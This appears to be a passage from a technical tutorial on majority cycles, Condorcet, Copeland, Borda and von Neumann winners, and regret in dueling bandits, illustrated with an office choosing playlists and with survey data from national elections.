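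A rule that always returns a ranking must violate one of the theorem's other conditions. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first choices, violates independence, so the order of A and B can depend on whether C is on the ballot. This is a drawback for a decision maker who may add or remove arms, but it seems easier to accept than a dictator. The theorem requires a complete ranking, while the office needs only one playlist. It also doesn't cover rules that take into account how strongly people prefer one option to another.

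Livson and colleagues also give the theorem a geometric form. They draw each of the six rankings of three options as a triangle whose corners are its three pairwise preferences. Two triangles share an edge if their rankings differ by swapping two neighbouring options. The triangles form a ring whose two rims correspond to the two possible cycles, A-B-C-A and A-C-B-A. If preferences must be transitive, either cycle implies that every option is better than every other, so both amount to the same contradiction and the rims have to be glued together. Because the cycles run in opposite directions, the gluing needs a twist, which produces a Klein bottle, a closed surface with no distinct inside and outside. (Filling in the rims before gluing gives a different one-sided surface, the real projective plane.) Quanta Magazine reported the result in October 2026 in *How Voting Is Like a Klein Bottle*.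 The result reformulates Arrow's theorem but isn't a new proof, so it doesn't change which rules are possible.

### Options that differ in several ways

So far the arms have been a short list of separate items, but often they are points on a scale, such as music volume. If there is only one scale and everyone prefers settings closer to their own ideal, the median user's ideal is a Condorcet winner. With two or more scales, this is usually no longer true, and the cycles can become much larger.

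Suppose playlists differ in tempo and loudness, both measured relative to what user 1 likes best. User 1's ideal is then (0, 0). User 2 wants the music 40 units faster, at (40, 0), and user 3 wants it 40 units louder, at (0, 40). Each user prefers whichever playlist is closer to their ideal. The office begins with a compromise at (10, 10), and someone proposes four alternatives in turn:

| Playlist | Users who prefer it to the previous one | Distance from user 1 | Distance from user 2 | Distance from user 3 |
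|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | – | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 |
| (29, 29) | 2 and 3 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| (29, −28) | 1 and 2 | 40.3 | 30.1 | 73.9 |
| (−28, −28) | 1 and 3 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| (67, 67) | 2 and 3 | 94.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 |

Each proposal wins by two votes to one, but the last playlist is more than twice as far from every user as the first. All three users would therefore vote to return to the first playlist, which completes a cycle. This can happen because two users gain a little from each proposal while, in most rounds, the third loses a lot, and the size of that loss doesn't affect the result of a majority vote.

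Majority cycles are normal when options differ along several dimensions. Richard McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) showed that these cycles can generally be expected to take in almost the whole space, so a series of majority votes can lead from nearly any point to nearly any other. Norman Schofield proved a related result in 1978 for preferences that vary smoothly but need not depend on distance. The exceptions are cases in which some point beats or ties all others, for instance because users with opposing wishes balance exactly around it.

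These results show that a path exists, but someone still has to find it and get each proposal onto the agenda. A decision maker with a fixed list of K arms has far fewer paths. Grofman and Uhlaner note that cycles should be common under this theory, yet people almost never observe them.

### Whether cycles protect minorities

In *Pluralism and Social Choice*, Miller (1983) argued that cycles may be good for democracy, although most of this literature treats them as a defect. Pluralists, who see politics as a contest between many overlapping groups, hold that certain patterns of preference keep a political system stable. Miller observed that these are essentially the patterns that produce cycles under majority rule. He concluded that we may not want collective choices to be consistent, because their instability may help the political system survive.

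Miller's later paper *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (1992) makes part of the argument precise with a short proof. Miller calls a voter a permanent winner if they are on the winning side for every pair of options, and a permanent loser if they are always on the losing side. Any permanent winner's ranking is the same as the majority preference, and any permanent loser's ranking is its exact reverse. Neither a ranking nor its reverse contains a cycle, so a population with a majority cycle has no permanent winners or losers.

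In the office without D, each user wins two of the pairwise votes and loses one. If users 1 and 2 instead both ranked the playlists A-B-C and user 3 ranked them C-B-A, A would be the Condorcet winner and there would be no cycle, but user 3 would lose every vote.

Minorities can also gain from a cycle by joining forces. In another of Miller's examples, a group decides two yes-or-no questions. Suppose the office must choose between songs and instrumentals and between loud and quiet music. Users 1 and 2 prefer songs, and users 1 and 3 prefer loud music, so the majority position is loud songs. But user 2 cares more about quiet music, and user 3 cares more about instrumentals, so both prefer quiet instrumentals to loud songs. Each is in the minority on the question they care about most, but together they can outvote user 1. The result is a cycle through all four combinations.

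The protection has limits, some of which Miller himself pointed out. The absence of a cycle doesn't imply that anyone is a permanent loser. Being a permanent winner or loser also matters less than it sounds, because winning or losing a vote between two options that were never going to be chosen makes no difference to a user. In the office with D, nobody is a permanent loser, yet D is still the Condorcet winner because it beats every option in the cycle. Everyone gets their second choice, and no one needs an unstable outcome to be protected.

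When the cycle does include the best arms, it helps a minority only if the group keeps revisiting its choice. Political groups usually do this, and an office that picks a playlist every morning could too. But if a learner settles on A for the rest of the run, user 2 hears their least favourite playlist every day, even though a majority would prefer C.

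## How often a population has a Condorcet winner

McGarvey's theorem shows that any pattern of majorities can occur, but not how often cycles occur. Some kinds of preferences rule out cycles. For others, researchers have calculated how often a Condorcet winner exists, or counted how often one appears in real data.

### Preferences that guarantee a winner

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a group has a Condorcet winner if its preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the arms can be lined up so that every user has a favourite and, of any two arms on the same side of it, prefers the nearer one. Volume settings are a natural example. Suppose five listeners like the music best at volumes 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, so the median is 5. Volume 5 gets the votes of the listeners at 2, 3 and 5 against any louder setting, because the louder setting is further from all three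 favourites. It gets the votes of those at 5, 6 and 9 against any quieter setting, so it wins every comparison by at least three votes to two. If the number of users is even, there can be two medians, which may tie.

Black's argument counts heads, and it can fail for the population matrix. Suppose three users choose between quiet, medium and loud music. User 1's ranking is quiet-medium-loud, user 2's is medium-quiet-loud and user 3's is loud-medium-quiet. These rankings are single-peaked, and medium wins the head count. But the users could have these probabilities:

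| | Loud over medium | Medium over quiet | Quiet over loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| User 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| User 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Population | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

The population has a majority cycle, even though each user satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. The guarantee extends to the population matrix if users waver only because their ideal volume changes from day to day. One can then take the median of all users' ideals across all days.

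Single-peakedness is a special case of value restriction, a condition that Amartya Sen published in 1966. It requires every set of three arms to include one that nobody ranks first, nobody ranks second, or nobody ranks last among the three. With volume settings, nobody ranks the middle one of the three last. A heavy-metal playlist that everyone either loves or hates can also prevent a cycle, because nobody ranks it second.

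To see why this works, suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Because any two majorities overlap, at least one user must rank the arms A-B-C, another B-C-A and another C-A-B. Each arm then comes first for one of these users, second for another and last for the third, which violates value restriction.

Large groups rarely meet such conditions exactly. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) points out that a large data set tends to contain practically every possible ranking. A single user with an unusual ranking is enough to violate the condition, but usually not to create a cycle.

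For arms that differ in several ways, Charles Plott's condition from 1967 is much stricter. One user's ideal must be at the centre, and the other users must form pairs whose ideals lie in exactly opposite directions from it. At most one member of each pair can then prefer any given alternative to the centre. If user 1's ideal is at the centre and users 2 and 3 want the music 40 units faster and 40 units slower, user 1's ideal wins. If user 3 also wants it one unit louder, other points beat user 1's ideal and no point beats all the rest. But those points would differ from user 1's ideal by too little for anyone to hear, and a short list of playlists could still have a winner.

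### Random rankings of a few arms

At the opposite extreme, each user's ranking is independent of the others', and all rankings are equally likely. Social choice theorists call this model impartial culture.

With three arms and three users, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle requires one user for each of the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, or one for each of their reverses. Three users can hold each set of rankings in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations have a cycle. The other 204, or 94.4 percent, have a Condorcet winner.

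For a very large number of users, the probability falls to 91.2 percent. An arm has an even chance of beating each of its two rivals, so if the results were independent, it would beat both with probability 1/4. But a user who ranks A above B is more likely than not to rank A above C too, which gives A's two margins a correlation of 1/3. For normally distributed margins, the chance that both are positive is

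1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

Each of the three arms has this chance, and at most one can win, so the total is 0.912.

Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, restate a formula by Robert May for any number of arms. It gives these chances of a winner when there are very many users:

| Arms | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
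| Chance of a winner | 91% | 82% | 75% | 68% | 51% | 32% | 9% |

In small groups with an odd number of users, the probability of a winner is close to the figure for three arms. Ties make a winner much less likely when the number of users is even. With two users, for instance, a winner exists only if both have the same favourite.

In this model, the population that the users come from has no overall preference between arms, so any winner wins by chance. With 10,000 users, an arm typically gets between 49.5 and 50.5 percent of the votes against a rival, so even a slight shared preference can decide the result. The Mallows model includes such a preference through a reference ranking, and other rankings are less likely the more swaps of neighbouring arms separate them from it. If each swap halves the probability, a user ranks the top arm of three above the second with probability 0.67 and above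 the third with probability 0.76. As the number of users grows, the chance that the top arm is the Condorcet winner approaches 1.

### Few users and many arms

Elections usually have many voters and few candidates. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Winning in the Limit* that recommender systems and language model training on human feedback may instead have few users and many options.

May proved in 1971 that when a fixed number of users, three or more, rank K arms at random, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero as K grows, at least as fast as 1/√K. He also found the exact rate for three users. The exact rate for larger groups remained unknown until Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, showed that it is K^(−(k−1)/k) for 2k − 1 users. With three users, the probability is about 2.78/√K, or roughly a quarter for 100 arms and just under 3 percent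 for 10,000.

The exponent depends on how highly users must rank an arm for it to beat all its rivals. Let x, y and z be arm A's positions in the three rankings as fractions from the top, so x = 0.1 means that user 1 prefers a tenth of the arms to A. A rival beats A if at least two users prefer it, and the probability of this is about xy + yz + xz when the fractions are small. With about K rivals, A is likely to lose to at least one unless this probability is around 1/K or less, which typically requires x, y and z to each be at most about 1/√K. The probability that three independent positions are all that small is about K^(−3/2). Any of the K arms could be the Condorcet winner, so the probability that one exists is about K × K^(−3/2) = K^(−1/2).

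With 2k − 1 users, a rival needs k votes to beat A, so to be the Condorcet winner, A has to be roughly in the top K^(−1/k) fraction of every user's ranking. The probability of this is about K^(−(2k−1)/k). Any of the K options could be the winner, so we multiply by K, which gives Sauermann's rate of K^(−(k−1)/k). The exponent is −2/3 for five users and −0.98 for 99.

With an unlimited number of users, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/K, where K is the number of options. Option A's margin against each rival is the sum of a common part, which reflects how much the users happen to like A, and a part specific to that rival, which has twice the variance. To win, A needs a common part large enough to outweigh the most negative of the K − 1 specific parts, which is about √(2 ln K) standard deviations below zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance of this is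 1/K². Any of the K options could be the winner, but only one can be, so the total probability is K times this, or 1/K.

Sauermann proved that a winner is least likely when users draw their rankings from the K rotations of a single order, such as the three office rankings. Some researchers had thought that random rankings were the worst case. When three users draw from these rotations, a winner exists only if at least two of them draw the same ranking, which has probability (3K − 2)/K², or 3 percent for 100 arms.

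In practice, some arms are better than others. Sauermann uses this to explain why a group of friends can usually agree on a holiday rental despite having many options. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested how much such differences help produce a Condorcet winner. In their version of the Luce model, every arm has a positive weight. A user picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the remaining arms in the same way, and so on. Equal weights make every ranking equally likely.

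Liu and colleagues proved that if the weights stay within fixed bounds, the probability of a winner still falls at Sauermann's rate, apart from logarithmic factors, even if one arm has a much larger weight than the others. Suppose the favourite has weight 10 and its 1,000 rivals have weight 1 each. A user prefers the favourite to a given rival with probability 10/11. In a population of three users, at least two prefer the rival about 2.3 percent of the time, so the favourite loses to about 23 of the 1,000 rivals on average.

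This result applies to small panels. In the population the three users come from, the favourite beats each rival with probability 0.91 and is clearly the Condorcet winner. A company that asked three annotators to rank 1,000 responses might find no winner and wrongly conclude that its users have none. With 99 annotators, the favourite would almost never lose to a given rival, and the list of responses would have to be astronomically long before a loss to any of them became likely.

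More populations have a cycle than lack a Condorcet winner, because a cycle can occur among arms that all lose to the winner. Suppose three users rank 99 arms at random, and divide the arms into 33 groups of three. Each group has a 5.6 percent chance of forming a cycle, so the chance that none does is 0.944 to the power of 33, or about 15 percent. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 85 percent. Liu and colleagues proved that the chance of no cycle also falls exponentially with the number of arms under their Luce model. This matters for language models because a single score per response can't represent a cycle.

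### What surveys of voters show

Barbaro and Kurella found almost no cycles in elections, although these models suggest that cycles should be fairly common. They used surveys of about 1,700 respondents each from 253 national elections held in 59 countries between 1996 and 2021. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned these ratings into rankings, treating equal ratings as ties and placing unrated options last.

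No cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections, and only one did in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011. Including cycles beneath a winner, there were only five in about 8,000 groups of three options, compared with the roughly 700 that random rankings would have produced.

A survey is only a sample, so chance could have hidden a cycle or created one. A bootstrap test checked for this by drawing 10,000 new samples from each survey's respondents, with repeats allowed, and looking for cycles in each. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle. For Peru's presidential election, 73.9 percent of the samples gave a consistent order.

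Peru's cycle disappeared when Barbaro and Kurella applied weights to correct for groups of voters the survey had under-represented. None of the 10,000 weighted samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7 percent of them. In one other case, Croatia in 2007, weighting instead produced cycles in 11.4 percent of samples. Suitable weights were available for only some of the elections.

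Ties are a bigger complication. Barbaro and Kurella cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that in most of them no party strictly beat all the others. Each of those elections still had at least one unbeaten party, so the two studies differ over ties, not cycles.

Barbaro and Kurella attribute the lack of cycles to ideology. Voters give lower ratings to parties further from them on a left-right scale, so among any three parties, relatively few voters rank the middle one last. This makes preferences approximately single-peaked.

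The Dutch election of 2017 shows why this is enough even when the results are close. Among the 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also beat GroenLinks. Reversing the first two results would create a cycle, and 16 extra respondents with the ranking GroenLinks-VVD-D66 could reverse both. But only 50 respondents had that ranking, which puts the centrist party last. Extra respondents with any other ranking would help reverse at most one of the two results.

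Ideology has more than one dimension, however. Barbaro and Kurella needed two dimensions to account for the ratings in 34 percent of the elections, and three in another 49 percent. McKelvey's theorem implies that cycles would be normal if parties could take any position in such a space. But in these elections, voters had only a few fixed positions to choose from.

The survey results are weak evidence about the users of a product. Parties compete over conflicts that voters recognise, such as left against right, and playlists may have no equivalent. Barbaro and Kurella also converted each person's ratings into a consistent ranking, so their method can't detect cycles in one person's preferences or measure how much people waver. A Condorcet winner may also be few people's favourite, as with D66, which received only 12 percent of the vote in 2017.

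Online polls are closer to everyday group decisions than political elections are, and they have a Condorcet winner less often. In the data *BallotRank* (2026) compiles, a Condorcet winner exists in 99.6 percent of 538 US ranked-choice elections and 98.7 percent of 1,070 Scottish council elections, but in only 73.6 percent of 22,309 polls from a free online voting service. Some of the polls without a winner probably had few voters and ended in ties, so the share with cycles may be well below 26 percent.

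### Search engines with many rankers

The number of arms can be far larger when a search engine compares ways of ranking documents. In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) used a Microsoft data set to build 136 rankers, each ordering documents by a single feature, such as how many important pages link to them. For every pair of rankers, they simulated 400,000 comparisons based on clicks on a list that combined both rankers' results. They then drew 10,000 random subsets of rankers of each size and counted how many had a Condorcet winner.

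When Zoghi and colleagues simulated users who want to learn about several sides of a topic and keep reading after they find a good result, the share of subsets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the subsets grew, and the full set of 136 rankers had none. The same 136 rankers did have a Condorcet winner when the simulated users were looking for one particular page. Zoghi and colleagues suspect that users who read more results are more likely to produce cycles of the kind found in nontransitive dice. The listener who compared playlists by one random song from each had this kind of cycle.

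The experiment can't show how often differences in taste lead to cycles, because it involved no real users. The simulated clicks all relied on the same expert judgements of which documents were relevant. All the subsets also came from a single matrix, so the 10,000 draws are not independent cases. And a search company would not normally have to choose between rankers that each use only one feature.

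The number of arms explains part of the contrast with elections, but the structure of preferences seems to matter more. With nine options and random rankings, a winner would exist only about 55 percent of the time, so short ballots alone can't explain why cycles are so rare among voters. In the search data, changing how the simulated users read was enough to produce a winner among all 136 rankers. Adding options makes a winner less likely mainly when preferences have little structure. If everyone always follows a single-peaked ranking of volume settings and there are no ties, a Condorcet winner exists whether there are three settings or a hundred.

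## What to choose when no arm beats all others

When the office drops playlist D, it loses its Condorcet winner but still has to play something. Three replacements for the Condorcet winner are common, and each exists for every preference matrix:

- A Copeland winner is an arm that beats the largest number of other arms.
- A Borda winner is an arm with the highest average probability of beating the other arms, known as its Borda score.
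- A von Neumann winner is a lottery over arms that beats or ties every arm on average. If w(i) is the probability that the lottery plays arm i, then w(1)P(1,j) + … + w(K)P(K,j) must be at least one half for every arm j.

Social choice theorists call the von Neumann winner a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn worked out the theory in 1984. Dudík and colleagues later brought it to dueling bandits as the von Neumann winner.

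For the office, the three rules give:

| | Arms beaten, with D | Borda score, with D | Lottery, with D | Arms beaten, without D | Borda score, without D | Lottery, without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| **B** | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| **C** | 1 | 0.44 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| **D** | 3 | 0.67 | 1 | – | – | – |

With D on the list, all three rules choose it. The Copeland and von Neumann rules always choose a Condorcet winner if there is one. Under the Copeland rule, this is because no other arm can beat as many rivals. Under the von Neumann rule, it is because a lottery that sometimes played another arm would lose to the Condorcet winner on average. The Borda rule does not always choose the Condorcet winner, but it chooses D here because D wins by wide margins.

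Without D, the Copeland and Borda rules produce a three-way tie, so the office still has no single choice. The von Neumann rule gives a definite answer. Suppose a lottery plays A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Against A, it has a 0.5 chance of winning when it draws A, 0.43 when it draws B and 0.57 when it draws C, so it wins at least half the time only if c is at least as large as b. Similarly, it wins at least half the time against B only if a is at least c, and against C only if b is at least a. All three conditions can hold only if the probabilities are equal, so each must be 1/3.

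If the margins in a cycle of three arms differ, each arm's probability is proportional to the margin of the duel between the other two. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.55, so the lottery is uniform. If A's probability of beating B rises to 0.6, the lottery becomes 1/4 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/2 for C. A is played less often even though it does better against B, because B is the only arm that beats C, and a weaker B makes C a safer choice.

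For three options, Condorcet proposed ignoring the narrowest majority in the cycle and following the other two. Many modern voting rules do the same when there are three options, according to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024). This method doesn't help the office, where the three majorities are equally narrow.

### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

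The proof treats the choice as a game. Let M(i,j) = P(i,j) − P(j,i) be the margin of arm i over arm j. Two players each choose a lottery over the arms, and the first player receives the average margin of their arm over the other player's. If the lotteries are p and q, this payoff is pᵀMq. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the most the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second player can hold them:

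max over p of min over q of pᵀMq = min over q of max over p of pᵀMq = v.

The game is symmetric because M(j,i) = −M(i,j), so the second player's best guarantee is also v. The second player can therefore limit the first player to −v, but no lower. This means v = −v, so v is zero. The first player's best lottery thus has an average margin of at least zero against every arm, which makes it a von Neumann winner.

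The proof does not require the users or the population to have a ranking. Linear programming, a standard method, finds the lottery quickly. Ties can allow several such lotteries, but Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that there is only one whenever the number of users is odd and each has a fixed ranking without ties.

### When the rules disagree

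Suppose 60 percent of users rank three playlists A-B-C, 40 percent rank them B-C-A, and everyone always picks the playlist they rank higher. A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B is the Borda winner, because it beats C every time and so has a Borda score of (0.4 + 1)/2 = 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C.

A is the favourite of 60 percent and the last choice of everyone else, whereas B is everyone's first or second choice. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring this kind of broad acceptability. The usual criticism is that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. (Borda scores also turn up in the training of language models, where a single score is fitted to everyone's comparisons.)

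The two rules can't disagree completely, because a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, as Brandt and colleagues note. It beats every rival with a probability above one half, and Borda scores always average one half. Nanson's rule, from 1883, uses this fact to combine them. It repeatedly removes every arm whose Borda score is not above average and recalculates the scores. In the example, it removes C, and then A beats B.

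Jamieson and colleagues argue for the Borda winner with a more extreme example. Arm c beats every other arm with probability 0.51. Arm b loses to c with probability 0.51 but always beats the others. With ten arms, c has a Borda score of 0.51 and b has one of 0.94. If the arms were T-shirt designs, they say, b should clearly win. They add that b is easier to identify. At the error margin used earlier, establishing that c beats even one rival takes about 30,000 duels.

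Many different populations could produce this matrix. If every user has a fixed ranking, 51 percent must rank c first and b second, and 49 percent must rank b first and c last. Everyone prefers b to the other eight arms, so the 51 percent who prefer c to b also prefer c to those eight. Only 51 percent prefer c to any of the eight, so everyone else must rank c last. This is the 60–40 example again with a narrower majority and more arms. But the matrix could also describe identical users who each choose c over any other arm 51 percent of the time.

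### Cloned arms

A weakness of choosing the Borda winner is that the result depends on which other arms are on the list. In the 60–40 example, A would win under the Borda rule if C were absent. Every user ranks C directly below B, so C is in effect a slightly worse version of B, yet adding it makes B the winner.

Social choice theorists call B and C clones. Users may prefer one clone to another, but all the clones in a group compare the same way with any arm outside it. A rule that responds to clones lets whoever draws up the list influence the result. In the T-shirt example with fixed rankings, all nine arms other than c are clones. If they are nine quite different designs, the 49 percent who rank c last probably dislike it. If they are nine shades of the same design, these rankings may show only that those users prefer that design to c. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so choosing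 a rule involves judging the list as well as the users.

The Copeland rule has the same problem even with exact copies. Suppose the office, still without D, lists playlist A twice. The second copy gives C an extra win, because C beats both copies, while A and B each beat only one arm. C therefore becomes the sole Copeland winner. It also becomes the Borda winner, with a score of 0.52 against 0.50 for each copy of A and 0.48 for B.

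The von Neumann winner still plays B and C with probability 1/3 each, and the two copies of A share the remaining third. Dudík and colleagues consider this a major advantage, because a learner choosing between decision rules may well have many identical ones to choose from. Near-copies are a little more troublesome. If one version of A beats the other with probability 0.501 and they do equally well against B and C, the better version gets the whole third. Halpern and colleagues point out that even an arbitrarily close copy can change the lottery in this way. A developer who expects similar responses to get similar probabilities would notice the change, though users would hardly notice a switch between two nearly identical versions.

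### The axioms behind maximal lotteries

In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that two requirements are enough to single out maximal lotteries. Population-consistency requires that if two separate groups of users would both accept the same lottery, the combined group accepts it too. Composition-consistency requires that adding a clone not change the probabilities of arms outside its set of clones, and that the set's total probability be divided as if its members were the only arms. If the office replaces A with a studio version and a live version, and two of the three listeners always prefer the studio version, that version should get all of A's probability.

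Rules that choose arms without a lottery can't meet both requirements, or even combine population-consistency with always choosing a Condorcet winner. Suppose one office has six listeners with fixed rankings of three playlists, two each with A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. The rankings are symmetric, so all three playlists tie. A second office has three listeners, two with A-C-B and one with C-B-A, and its Condorcet winner is A. A is acceptable in both offices. But if the offices merge, C beats both A and B by five votes to four, so C is the Condorcet winner and the rule has to reject A. If the first office broke its tie in favour of B or C, relabelling the playlists in the second would create the same conflict.

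Choosing by lottery avoids this problem because the first office's tie doesn't count as approval of A. The only maximal lottery in the first office is the uniform one, and the only one in the second office picks A for certain. The offices have no maximal lottery in common, so the requirement doesn't apply.

The conflict arises even in small populations. Brandt and colleagues used a computer search to show that with three options, every rule that always picks Condorcet winners faces it once there are eight voters, though some rules avoid it with seven. With four options and 12 voters, every such rule also has cases where a voter gets a better result by not voting.

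The theorem has some background conditions, such as that a tiny change in the population should rarely decide the result. Brandl and Brandt extend it to a finite number of voters, but it still requires an unlimited number of possible options. If the number of possible options is fixed, however large, some other rules also meet the requirements, but every lottery they choose must be approximately maximal.

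Brandl and colleagues also give an alternative set of requirements. It weakens composition-consistency to its first half, which concerns arms outside the clone group, and adds that the rule must choose a Condorcet winner if one exists. The main competitor, random dictatorship, picks a user at random and plays that user's favourite. It fails only the Condorcet requirement, so someone who accepts the others still has to decide whether a bare majority should always get its way.

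### How often the winners coincide

Dudík and colleagues constructed a five-arm matrix in which the rules choose very differently. Arm 4 beats arms 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 and arm 5 with probability 0.75, but loses to arm 1 with probability 0.75. No other arm beats three rivals, so arm 4 is the Copeland winner. It is also the Borda winner. The von Neumann winner never plays arm 4 and instead plays arms 1, 2 and 3 with equal probability. This mixture beats arm 4 with probability 0.52, because arm 1's large win outweighs the narrow losses of arms 2 and 3.

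Such cases are rare in search data. Zoghi and colleagues compared the rules on random sets drawn from their 136 ways of ranking search results. They counted an overlap with the von Neumann winner if its lottery gave any probability to the other rule's winner:

| Rules compared | Sets in which the winners overlapped |
|---|---|
| Copeland and von Neumann | 99.94% |
| Borda and von Neumann | 77.66% |
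| Copeland and Borda | 51.49% |

The first figure partly follows from the definitions, since the Copeland and von Neumann rules must agree whenever there is a Condorcet winner. A lottery over several arms also has more chances to overlap than a single arm does. But in more than a million matrices drawn from the same data, Dudík and colleagues found no lottery that used more than five arms, and the vast majority used one or three.

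The Borda and Copeland winners differ in about half of the sets, so the choice between these rules matters. One likely reason is that a ranker can get a high Borda score by beating weak rivals by wide margins, while the Copeland score counts wide and narrow wins equally. These results come from the same simulated clicks as before, so the overlap could be quite different for real users.

### Regret against each benchmark

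A learner's regret depends on the winner it is measured against. For Copeland regret, an arm's shortfall is the share of other arms that the Copeland winner beats minus the share that the arm beats. For Borda regret, it is the Borda winner's score minus the arm's score. With D on the list, A's shortfall is 0.67 for Copeland regret, 0.22 for Borda regret, and 0.17 for the usual regret against the Condorcet winner. The Copeland shortfall would still be 0.67 if D beat every rival with probability 0.51, so it is a poor measure of how dissatisfied users are.

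If D is removed, A, B and C are all Copeland and Borda winners, so a learner that settles on any one of them has no regret by either measure. Dudík and colleagues instead measure regret against the single arm that would have done best against the learner's choices over the whole run. If the learner always plays A, C would have beaten A with probability 0.57, a shortfall of 0.067 per round or 667 over 10,000 rounds. To keep this regret low, the learner has to vary its choice as the von Neumann winner does.

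One method runs two copies of an ordinary bandit algorithm against each other. Each copy chooses an arm and gets a reward when its arm wins the duel. As the copies adapt to each other, their average play approaches a von Neumann winner. With K arms and T duels, regret grows roughly as √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors, even if preferences change during the run.

Algorithms that assume a Condorcet winner can fail badly without one. Zoghi and colleagues ran one on five rankers that had no Condorcet winner, and its Copeland regret kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Earlier methods for finding a Copeland winner had regret of order K² log T because they compared every pair of arms many times. Zoghi and colleagues proposed two better ones:

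- Copeland Confidence Bound keeps a high and a low estimate for each pair. It picks an arm that could still be a Copeland winner according to the high estimates and tests it against an opponent likely to prove otherwise. Its regret is of order K² + K log T, provided that there are only a few Copeland winners and that each loses to only a few arms.
- Scalable Copeland Bandits estimates an arm's score by repeatedly drawing a random opponent and duelling until it is clear which of the two is better. Under the same condition on losses, its regret is of order K log K × log T, which is better for long lists. With 200 arms, the K² term of the other method would dominate for longer than any experiment could last. The drawback is that it can waste many duels on pairs of poor arms that are almost evenly matched.

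In *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*, Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa (2016) derived the lowest long-run regret that any consistently good algorithm can achieve, and found an algorithm that achieves it. On sets of 16 search rankers, the regret bound for the Copeland Confidence Bound algorithm was about 1,000 times this minimum.

They also explain why finding a Copeland winner can take more duels than finding a Condorcet winner. In their example, arm 1 beats arms 2, 3 and 4 with probability 0.6, and those three form a cycle in which each win has probability 0.9. If a Condorcet winner is guaranteed to exist, the learner can rule out any arm that clearly loses to one other arm. At the error margin used earlier, about 19 duels for each pair in the cycle rule out arms 2, 3 and 4, leaving arm 1 as the winner. Without that guarantee, the learner also has to check that arm 1 loses to fewer arms than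 the others do, and each of arm 1's contests is closer and takes about 300 duels.

Finding a Borda winner looks easier because it reduces to an ordinary bandit problem. If the learner duels arm i against a random opponent, the chance that i wins is its Borda score. Jamieson and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the preference matrix, no method needs substantially fewer duels than dueling random opponents does. But the random opponents are often poor arms, and users are shown them while the learner works out which of the best arms is slightly better.

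The disadvantage is clearest when preferences may change from round to round. In *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), Akash, Gajane and Singh study algorithms that must handle both fixed and arbitrarily changing preferences without being told which they face. Saha and Gaillard had achieved this in 2022 for two-arm duels in which the same arm remains the Condorcet winner throughout. Akash and colleagues extend the result to rounds that show several arms and reveal only the winner. They fill all the places with copies of just two arms, which turns the round into a slightly noisier duel. With four places, for instance, a preference of 0.8 appears as 0.7.

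Their bounds for the two benchmarks, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors, are:

| Benchmark | Fixed preferences | Changing preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet winner | sum over the other arms of log T / gap | √(KT) |
| Borda winner | K² + sum over the other arms of K log T / gap² | K√T + K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |

The gap here is how far an arm falls short of the benchmark. With 10 arms (K), a million rounds (T) and changing preferences, √(KT) is about 3,200, while K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) alone is about 21,500. No algorithm can improve on T^(2/3) growth for the Borda winner. The lower Condorcet figure depends on one arm remaining the Condorcet winner however preferences change, a strong assumption for a divided population.

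### Whether a von Neumann winner is fair to minorities

A lottery over several arms seems to give everyone something. Liu and colleagues show that, under their Luce model, a language model trained towards a von Neumann winner will very probably spread its answers over several responses. They present this as a way of "preserving minority preferences".

In the simplest case, there are only two arms. If 51 percent of users always prefer A and 49 percent always prefer B, A is the Condorcet winner, so the von Neumann winner plays A every time and the 49 percent never get the arm they prefer. If two percent of users switch from A to B, it plays B every time. Random dictatorship would play A 51 percent of the time before the switch and 49 percent after it. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) raises the related concern that a maximal lottery can change considerably with the mix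 of groups in the population, and proposes choosing a lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes.

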